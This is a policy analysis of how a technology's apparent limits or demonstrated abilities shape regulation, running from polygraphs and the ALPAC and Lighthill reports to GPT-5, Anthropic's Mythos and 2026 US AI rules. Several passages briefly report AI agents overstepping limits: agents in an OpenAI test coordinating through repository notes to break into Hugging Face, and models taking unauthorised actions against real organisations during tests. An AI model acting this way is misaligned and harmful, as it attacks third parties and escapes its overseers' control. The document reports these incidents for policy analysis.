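If legislators ban a product only because it makes too many mistakes, they lose their reason once its makers fix those mistakes, and some technologies improve faster than others. The polygraph's basic parts had hardly changed since the 1920s, so OTA's findings still held when Congress acted on them in 1988. Microsoft, by contrast, took little more than a year to remove most of the error that *Gender Shades* had measured, and did so before San Francisco passed its ban.

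Fixing a published flaw does not always make a product fit for its use. Virginia's 98% standard measures how often the software finds someone who is in the database. If the person in a video is not in the database, every match is wrong, however high the software's score. The screening problem that OTA described is also hard to fix. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty, improving the test's accuracy from 95% to 99% would still leave it accusing far more innocent people than guilty ones. For even half of the people it identifies to be guilty, it must falsely accuse no more than about one innocent person in 1,000.

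Legislators can therefore make a rule last longer by basing it on the errors that matter in a particular use, rather than on an average score. But some objections to a technology do not depend on errors, and may get stronger as it improves. A city that fears constant surveillance, for example, has more reason to worry if face recognition works well. Campaigners who talk mainly about mistakes may win a ban sooner, because mistakes are easy to measure and hard to defend, but they also tell the makers what to fix to get the ban lifted.

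The longer-lasting rules had reasons behind them other than the technology's limits. The polygraph law forbids examiners to ask about religion, politics or sexual behaviour in most of the private tests it allows, and a perfectly accurate machine would make those questions more intrusive. Bishop and Wagner argued that voters need some way to check results independently of the software, such as a paper record. Voters would still need this even if nobody could find a flaw in the code.

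If a product's flaw was the only good reason to restrict it, the restriction can reasonably end once the flaw is fixed, because keeping it would deprive people of something useful. But it matters who has to show that the flaw is gone. California's ban on face recognition in body cameras ended on a fixed date, whether or not the software had become reliable, and supporters would have had to pass a new law to keep it. But a voting machine needs the state's approval before any county can use it, so the maker has to get it through the tests.

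## When disappointment cut funding but brought no new rules

A government that reads evidence of a technology's limits may stop funding it. The United States largely did this with machine translation after 1966, and Britain did it with much of its AI research after 1973. Neither government then made rules on how people could build or use these technologies. Makers of hydrogen cars and driverless cars later missed their own deadlines, and regulators seldom treated this as a reason to act.

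### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, but the results read well. Over roughly the next ten years the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The agencies funding this work, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, then asked for independent advice, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

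ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost. For quality, it drew on tests in which people read raw machine translations, machine translations corrected by an editor, and human translations of the same Russian documents. Readers did worse with the machine versions than with the human one.

| Text | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
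|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, corrected | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% | 11% | 23% |

The committee also printed samples from four systems. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned serotonin into "gray-fineness".

Machine translation did not save time or much money either. The Air Force's service, which used human editors, took 109 days to deliver an average document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or 78 days for a 10,000-word document. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for its edited machine translations, compared with $40 for staff translators and $33 for contractors.

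Translators were also plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC admitted that it might have taken a different attitude if anyone had urgently needed machine translation, so its advice depended on weak demand as well as poor results.

The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It did not count translations that needed a human editor. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thought the committee was right to be sceptical but unfair in places. Two of the four systems it sampled were still experimental, and it compared them with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. When it asked translators to correct machine output, eight found this harder than translating, eight found it easier and six noticed little difference, but the main report emphasised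 the complaints.

The committee documented a limit on what machines could do in the 1960s, at the prices of the time. It did not show that machine translation was impossible, and it quoted Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical.

Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, wrote that it led to the "virtual elimination" of government support, though he called the cut timely because existing projects had nearly reached the limits of the computers and linguistics of the day. But the decline had already begun. The universities of Washington and Michigan ended their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no money after 1963. Soon after the report came out, Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that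 few American institutions still had projects. Wayne State University kept going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The report probably turned a decline into a near halt, and then made it hard for anyone to start again.

The report also did more damage than its backers wanted. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, feared that people who read it by itself would stop funding all computer research on language. He had Pierce add a plea for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that research.

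The committee made nine recommendations, all about translation research or practice, such as measuring quality, reducing delays and producing better reference works. It had found raw machine output "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong", which could matter a great deal to an intelligence analyst, but it proposed no limit on how agencies could rely on that output. Agencies kept using it, and a decade later, according to Troike, programs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base were among those producing thousands of usable translations every year.

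A rule might have achieved little, because the readers were mostly specialists and anyone could see that a phrase like "maritime piglet" was a mistake. Lehmann (1978) found that some projects survived on reduced budgets where people needed a lot of translation quickly, as in Canada and the European Common Market.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council faced a similar decision in the early 1970s. AI researchers were sending it more and more applications, and the University of Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked for the opinion of Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI. Lighthill spent 39 days on his survey, which the council published with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

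Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular jobs and to study the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". This work included programs that played games, solved puzzles or moved blocks around a table. He thought its results were discouraging enough to raise doubts about whether AI was a single field.

His main technical explanation was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a robot can take any of ten actions at each step. It has 100,000 plans of five steps, but 10 billion plans of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster could search plans only three steps longer in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. A program that could handle blocks on a table would therefore need more than faster computers to handle an ordinary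 kitchen.

A program can avoid most of the search if it has information about which plans are worth considering. Lighthill observed that people had supplied this information in the successful programs. He praised DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, but attributed its success to the detailed knowledge of chemistry its makers had built in. Its success was therefore little evidence that a machine could soon reason about everything else.

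This was a strong argument against blind search but a weaker one against AI in general, because a machine might learn which possibilities to ignore. Lighthill thought learning was practical in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He also considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach". Both judgements were reasonable in 1972, and engineers later overcame both limits with faster computers and far more training examples.

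Some scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. He answered that one should check such predictions against how earlier ones had turned out. That was sensible advice for a council deciding on grants, but it gave officials little reason to ask what they would do if the scientists were right.

### Whether the report caused the cuts

Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly because of the Lighthill report. But the Edinburgh department was already in trouble. Richard Gregory, who had done much of its administrative work, left in 1970, and the remaining researchers argued over his duties and access to computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of its senior scientists, then sided with Lighthill in print.

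The council may also have wanted a particular conclusion. The historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was meant to be independent. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If Haigh is right, the council wanted to cut funding before it had Lighthill's evidence of AI's limits, though the report could still have made the cuts deeper or easier to defend.

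Haigh also disputes the common story that the report set off an international collapse, or "AI winter". Membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, so interest in AI was growing during the years of the supposed collapse. These figures do not show whether the leading laboratories kept their grants, because joining a group costs far less than running a laboratory.

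American laboratories did face a new legal restriction in 1973, when Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. The agency began to attach more conditions to its grants. Haigh traces the law to worries during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities, not to disappointment with robots.

British AI funding recovered under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" when a 1982 review led to a large government programme. That same year, Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report recommending better staff and facilities for AI at Edinburgh. Lighthill claimed that his criticism had helped AI there to flourish. Governments also paid for a boom in *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In his next column for Communications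 of the ACM, Haigh writes that the real AI winter, a slump of two decades, began when that boom ended.

### Hydrogen cars

Promoters can also save a failing promise by changing its date or its purpose. A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen and emits only water, so carmakers in the 1990s saw it as a replacement for the petrol engine. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler planned to have fuel cell cars in production by 2004, but no mass market had appeared by then. In 2013 Daimler, working with Ford and Nissan, aimed for affordable fuel cell cars by 2017. In 2020 it gave up on fuel cells for passenger cars and formed a venture with Volvo to put them in heavy trucks.

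*What happens after a hype?* (Ruef and Markard, 2010) found a similar pattern in fuel cells that heat and power buildings. After the excitement passed, newspapers covered fuel cells less and people lowered their hopes for particular products. But the broader vision of fuel cells as a clean source of energy survived, and companies kept working on them. Because the vision survives, the promise–requirement cycle can begin again with a new product, without anyone having to admit that the original promise failed.

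Evidence that a technology isn't ready is a reason to relax a rule that requires companies to use it. In California, optimism about fuel cells and later disappointment both helped to loosen such a rule, which required large carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. In 2003 the state's regulators let carmakers meet part of the requirement by building a total of about 250 fuel cell cars by 2008, instead of a larger number of battery cars. By 2008 both kinds of car were still expensive, and the regulators cut the number required for 2012 to 2014 from 25,000 to about 7,500, with plug-in hybrids making up the difference.

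### Driverless cars

In September 2012, California Governor Jerry Brown signed a law requiring the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to regulate driverless cars. At the signing, held at Google's headquarters, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years.

Congress took up driverless cars while hopes were still high. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that did not meet every federal safety standard. It would also have stopped states from setting their own design or performance standards for driverless cars. A similar bill passed a Senate committee that October but never reached a vote of the full Senate. Several Democrats, including Richard Blumenthal, thought it too weak on safety. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed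 Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death made their objections harder to overcome, and the bill died at the end of the year.

Most of the deadlines had not arrived when the bill failed, so missed deadlines cannot explain its failure. The failure left the states with powers that the bill would have taken away, so it did not deregulate anything.

Driverless car companies then missed their deadlines. Waymo, Google's former driverless car project, announced in 2018 that within about two years it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million rides a day. In spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless car company, Argo AI, in 2022. Members of Congress introduced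 new bills in 2020 and 2021, but none passed. The main federal measure of those years, a June 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes, responded to accidents rather than to delays.

An accident also ended Cruise, the driverless car company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

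Cruise and Waymo were both years behind their announced plans and both were carrying passengers in San Francisco, but only Cruise lost its permits. The accident and Cruise's account of it therefore explain the suspension much better than the missed deadlines do, though the comparison cannot show whether the accident or the account mattered more. The DMV could act within weeks because it already had the power to suspend permits, under a law California had passed when driverless cars were mostly a promise.

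Waymo kept its permits and expanded, and in 2026 it carries paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other cities. California passed another law in 2024, as the technology succeeded and driverless cars became common on its streets. From July 2026, the law lets police issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

### Why attention leaves with the money

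Disappointment can end a technology's funding and the government's interest in it at the same time. Well-funded promoters can fight a rule by hiring lobbyists and threatening to move jobs to another state. Once investors leave, promoters are less able to resist, so the structural window stays open longer. But the policy window closes because officials no longer see a problem to solve.

Regulators who hope to negotiate with a weakened industry may have little time to do so before it disappears. Brown cites van Lente's finding that a technology's advocates make bolder claims as doubts grow, because they have to keep their supporters, until they can no longer keep up the effort and expectations collapse. The supporters then move on to new fields that have not yet disappointed anyone.

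The two reports are only partial evidence for this explanation because there was no serious campaign to regulate machine translation in 1966 or British AI in 1973 that they could have stopped. They show that evidence of a technology's limits does not by itself create interest in regulation. Driverless cars are a closer test because Congress already had a bill, but disputes over state powers and the right to sue could have blocked later versions of the bill even if every company had met its deadlines.

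The reports did reopen one choice, whether to keep funding AI research. Haigh explains that early AI depended on a few government agencies because it needed costly computers and had produced little that anyone could sell. An agency could therefore halt much of the work by refusing a grant. A government has no such control over a company funded by private investment and sales.

Gene therapy does not fit the pattern, because officials watched it closely and kept funding it. It had proved much harder than its promoters expected, even for diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Regulators suspended trials after two patients in a French study developed leukaemia. Brown recounts that about six months later the British government promised £10 million over three years to revive the research. As with Cruise, regulators acted because someone had been hurt, and they already had the power to stop the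 work.

Lie detectors and voting machines do not fit this pattern either, since evidence of their limits led to restrictions. But both were already in use, and a product's faults give its users something to complain about. If a product is still mainly a promise, its failure mostly hurts investors and the researchers who lose their jobs.

AI companies sell widely used products and also promise far more capable ones. A disappointment like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 could therefore easily make legislators lose interest in limits on training future models, since the case for those limits depends on abilities that models do not yet have. Legislators would still remember the problems with current products, such as chatbots that give children bad advice.

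## How AI's apparent limits and demonstrated abilities moved policy

In August 2025, many people took the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was slowing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. If disappointments close policy windows and demonstrations open them, American officials should have become less interested in AI rules after GPT-5 and more interested after Mythos. The prediction about Mythos was much more accurate than the one about GPT-5.

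### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

GPT-5 was not much bigger than the models before it, although OpenAI had led people to expect that each new GPT number meant a much bigger model trained with far more computing power. *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called it a refinement that would once have had a name like GPT-4.5. The launch also went badly. The software that assigned each question to a version of the model broke, OpenAI restricted how much people could use it, and users disliked its new personality. Sam Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things". Within about a week, according to Transformer, the general view was that AI was fast approaching its limits.

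These complaints did not amount to a documented capability limit. Broken software can be repaired, and the critics were comparing GPT-5 with the expectations its name had raised, not with any specific promise. The best available measurement was evidence against a limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's existing exponential trend.

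A model can be on such a trend and still disappoint people. If the length of the tasks doubles every seven months, a model released four months after the last one will manage tasks about 50% longer, which many users will hardly notice. After 28 months, the tasks will be 16 times as long. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, and 29 months after GPT-4, so frequent releases had made steady progress look slow.

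METR's trend also had a weakness. At about the same time, METR reported that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that programmers could not use as it was, because it lacked tests or was badly written. This limit was more precise than any in the complaints about GPT-5, but it concerned the models' usefulness and was not evidence that they had stopped improving.

On August 9, two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Extracts in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* show that he was mostly attacking the prediction that a single model would suddenly pull ahead of all the others and leave one company in control. He saw five American companies competing closely, and open models that offered most of the ability at a fraction of the cost. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*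 (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that he also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". He added that the situation could change, and he did not write that progress had stopped.

Transformer warned that policymakers might believe in the slowdown anyway, that preparing for advanced AI might "seem less urgent", and that people like Sacks might have a false sense of security.

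The slowdown did not happen. Anthropic announced Mythos eight months later. Sacks had written that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 two OpenAI researchers had told a security conference how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By their account, agents struggling with security tasks in a test in early May began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, then shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. People had chosen the tasks, so the agents had not set their own ultimate goals, but they were doing far more for themselves than Sacks had described.

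His points about competition have held up better. OpenAI soon had a model with abilities similar to Mythos's, though this also meant that Anthropic's caution alone could not protect people for long.

### Whether the disappointment changed any policy

Transformer's warning is hard to confirm because the White House already had little interest in AI rules before GPT-5. President Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office, more than six months before the model's release. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and mainly tried to override state safety laws. Officials could have acted this way because of a false sense of security or because they were just continuing their existing policy.

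California moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 a technology trade association urged Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He signed it in September, weeks after GPT-5's launch, although he had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, when expectations for AI were higher. New York passed a similar law that December. Both states' rules are partly aimed at catastrophic harm, according to the law firm Pillsbury, even though a slowdown should have made such harm seem remote.

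Despite disappointment with GPT-5, companies still faced complaints in Congress about products people were already using. In the same week as Transformer's article, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta after Reuters found an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a disturbing policy regardless of how capable the next model would be.

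The talk of a slowdown may still have delayed preparations. Officials who started preparing for AI hacking in August 2025 would have had eight months before Mythos. But nobody can show that officials would have started then even if GPT-5 had impressed everyone.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

Anthropic said its Mythos model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. National Economic Council Director Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

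The same announcement that gave officials a reason to restrict models like Mythos also made federal agencies want to use it. The government had banned its agencies from using Anthropic's products, but according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, the White House was looking for ways around the ban.

That article, published on May 4, also reported a plan for the Pentagon to test the safety of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. The same day, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order on testing new models more generally. One of Axios' two sources said that work on the Pentagon plan had begun before Mythos. If that anonymous source was right, Mythos cannot have prompted the plan. But the plan covered only AI that governments used, so Mythos may still explain why officials later considered reviewing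 models before release.

Several of the ideas now under discussion had already appeared in Biden's executive order, which had required companies to give the government the results of their own safety tests. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos supplied a problem for policies that specialists had already worked out.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, at a ceremony with the heads of leading technology companies. He cancelled the signing at the last minute, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before their release. The order he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

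Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter period to Sacks, who by then was advising from outside the White House. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that he dropped his opposition once he had secured the shorter period. Axios' source said that Sacks also kept the review voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory, but CSIS found that the review was already voluntary in the leaked draft. The shorter period was still a real concession to the companies, because a 90-day delay would have used up nearly all of the 93-day lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured in December.

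The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under the review set up in Section 3, officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release.

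The section ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The tests in the order cover only hacking, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether its developer could lose control of it. Officials wrote the order after seeing a demonstration of hacking, so a demonstration may open a policy window only for rules on the ability that people have just seen.

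CSIS concluded that the "accelerationists", who want AI development to move as fast as possible, were still in charge, which was a fair reading of the order. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies.

### How a voluntary review became approval in practice

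Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology, and the public lost access to Fable.

According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the restrictions meant to stop the models from identifying software flaws. Officials had known since April what Mythos could do, and in June they learned that a safeguard might not work. The department was therefore responding to both a demonstrated ability and an apparent limit, and the limit made it act sooner because it was in the safeguard rather than the model.

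Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models is another possible explanation. The Brennan Center reports that people wondered whether the dispute had played a part, and that allies of the administration denied that it had.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. The controls did go against the disclaimer's spirit, but the disclaimer applies only to "this section" of the order, and the Commerce Department was using a separate power it already had. A company that relied on the disclaimer would have had no protection from the rest of the government.

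On June 26 OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On June 30 Anthropic announced, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

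Fable was unavailable for just under three weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. Both delays were short, but Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) had already concluded in mid-June that the United States now had both the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model from spreading. That is strong evidence against the claim that rules cannot alter AI's course, at least while an American company holds the model's weights.

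In early August officials presented the finished review process to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies at the White House, but would not publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but that officials did not clearly define either term, according to a person familiar with the briefing. The process apparently leaves out open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are among the models that worry Washington most, but a voluntary agreement with American companies could hardly have covered them.

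The progressive Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute both called the result licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress worried more about favouritism, since a president could secretly hold back one company's model and let a competitor release its own. Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, found in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the process was still unpublished in October. RANE warned that restricting releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

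An ordinary licensing law would at least tell companies what standard to meet and let them appeal. The policy window after Mythos allowed the government to hold back two leading models within a month, but the government had not yet produced rules that anyone outside a few companies could read.

CSIS's judgement that the accelerationists still prevailed was therefore out of date within two weeks. The mistake was easy to make because the order was mild. The strictest measure came from a department that the order had given only a consulting role.

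### Anthropic's proposal and the bills in Congress

On June 10, two days before the export controls, Anthropic asked for binding rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The full framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to an agency that could act on them.

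Quartz (2026) reported that a developer would be covered only if it used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that spent $50 million on an unusually efficient model would be exempt, however capable the model was. This answers part of Cochrane's objection that rules protect large companies from small ones, although a large company wrote the exemption.

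The proposal is much broader than the June order and lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development. Mythos had demonstrated only one of these, but Anthropic was worried about the others without a demonstration. Dario Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023, partly because of biological weapons. Mythos probably changed how many people would listen to Anthropic more than it changed what the company wanted.

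Congress moved more slowly. In July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for developing the most advanced models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought the package contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

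*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Could limit how fast abilities grow; makes developers liable for unintended actions that affect outsiders |
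| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's existing practice into law. This would be an odd outcome for an order that disclaimed licensing, but it would give companies a process they could see and challenge.

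The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company used a new model internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test inside the company, so a law that applied only when a company released a model to customers would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Only eight months passed between GPT-5 and Mythos, so a regulator that started work after 18 months might face models quite unlike those lawmakers had in mind when they created it.

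The administration has continued to act without Congress. In September it issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But by early December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

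### How much of this Mythos explains

The order is the easiest part to connect to Mythos. It came within two months, it concerns the ability Anthropic had announced, and officials had been working on little else in AI policy. CSIS thought the order was weak but traced its origins to Mythos.

The connection to the bills is weaker, because much else happened before December. During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Accidents like these can prompt legislators to act even if they ignore what a model can do in principle, as the crashes involving Uber's and Cruise's driverless cars did. Most Americans already wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and in November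 voters gave Democrats control of the next Congress. A legislator who drafted a strict bill in that month might have been thinking of Mythos, the break-ins or the next election.

People also fit new evidence to the policy they already prefer. In August 2025, Sacks treated closely matched models as a reason not to worry. In July 2026, he treated the strength of Kimi K3, a closely matched Chinese model, as a reason not to regulate. Kimi K3 was also a capability demonstration, but he used it to argue for closing the policy window. Transformer argued that governments should prepare whether or not GPT-5 impressed people.

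Events in Europe are a further reason for caution. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay went ahead even though AI's abilities were rising quickly and Mythos had been demonstrated.

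This is only a partial counterexample. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, five months before Mythos, so Mythos could at most have led the Commission to change its mind. The high-risk duties also mostly cover uses such as hiring, lending and policing, and a model's ability to break into a web browser is not evidence that software for sorting job applications is unfair. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, so European legislators were still willing to add rules where they could see the harm.

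Two episodes are too few to establish a general rule about how AI's demonstrated abilities and apparent limits affect policy, and these two differ too much for a fair comparison. GPT-5's critics were guessing about the general pace of progress, whereas Mythos threatened specific banks and hospitals with a kind of harm that officials already understood. The government also had a power it could use against Mythos immediately. In August 2025, it had no plan to regulate frontier models, so disappointment with GPT-5 could not have stopped one.

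A better test would include demonstrations that officials ignored, and there has been at least one. Transformer credits OpenAI's o3 with helping to persuade policymakers that AI was advancing quickly. But OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order a month later.

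## What this implies for when to act

A government that waits for another demonstration like Mythos may lose some of its options in the meantime, but if it acts sooner, it may use resources to protect options it never needs. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on, and where inevitability claims and capability limits enter it.

### The value of keeping restraint possible

Suppose a government can spend *C* now to keep restraint possible, for example by tracking AI chips. Let *p* be the chance that it will later want to restrain AI, *q* the chance that it will have lost the ability by then if it does nothing, *s* the chance that restraint would work, and *L* the loss that successful restraint would avert. Acting now pays if

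*C* < *p* × *q* × *s* × *L*

The numbers below are only an illustration, with *C* at 1 and *L* at 100.

| What the government believes | *p* | *q* | *s* | Right side | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | Yes |
| AI is inevitable, so restraint would almost certainly fail | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
| AI has hit a limit, so nobody is likely to need restraint | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | No |

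Believing that restraint would fail weakens the case for acting, and so does believing that nobody will need it. The first belief should change if a system of inspections works, and the second if a much more capable model appears.

With the other figures at their starting values, acting is worthwhile as long as *s* is above 10%. The argument from inevitability therefore works only if one is very pessimistic about restraint. A government can also raise *s*. If *s* starts at 5% and the government spends another 0.5 on inspection methods that raise it to 20%, the right side becomes 2, which is more than the total cost of 1.5.

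A capability limit may lower *q* as well as *p*, since slower progress gives a government more time. But people can misjudge a limit. An official who cut *p* to 5% after GPT-5's launch would have had to raise it again eight months later.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that acting now is certain to keep the option open. If chip tracking only cuts the chance of losing the option from 50% to 40%, the right side falls from 3 to 0.6, and acting now is no longer worthwhile. This matters for AI because several of Barnett's pathways, such as better algorithms, would remain available even if governments tracked every chip.

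It also treats the chances as independent. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that *p* is 35% and *q* is 90% with fast progress, but 5% and 10% with slow progress. The averages are still 20% and 50%, but the right side rises to 4.8, because the government tends to lose the option when it wants to use it. If restraint is also harder when progress is fast, say 15% likely to work compared with 45% when progress is slow, the right side drops to about 2.5.

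Restraint also does harm, such as delaying medicines, so *L* has to be what remains after subtracting that harm. A government might also restrain AI when it shouldn't. If keeping the option creates a 5% chance of a mistake that does 50 units of harm, that adds 2.5 to the downside of acting. The total is then 3.5, and acting is no longer worthwhile. John Cochrane would probably put the chance of such a mistake much higher.

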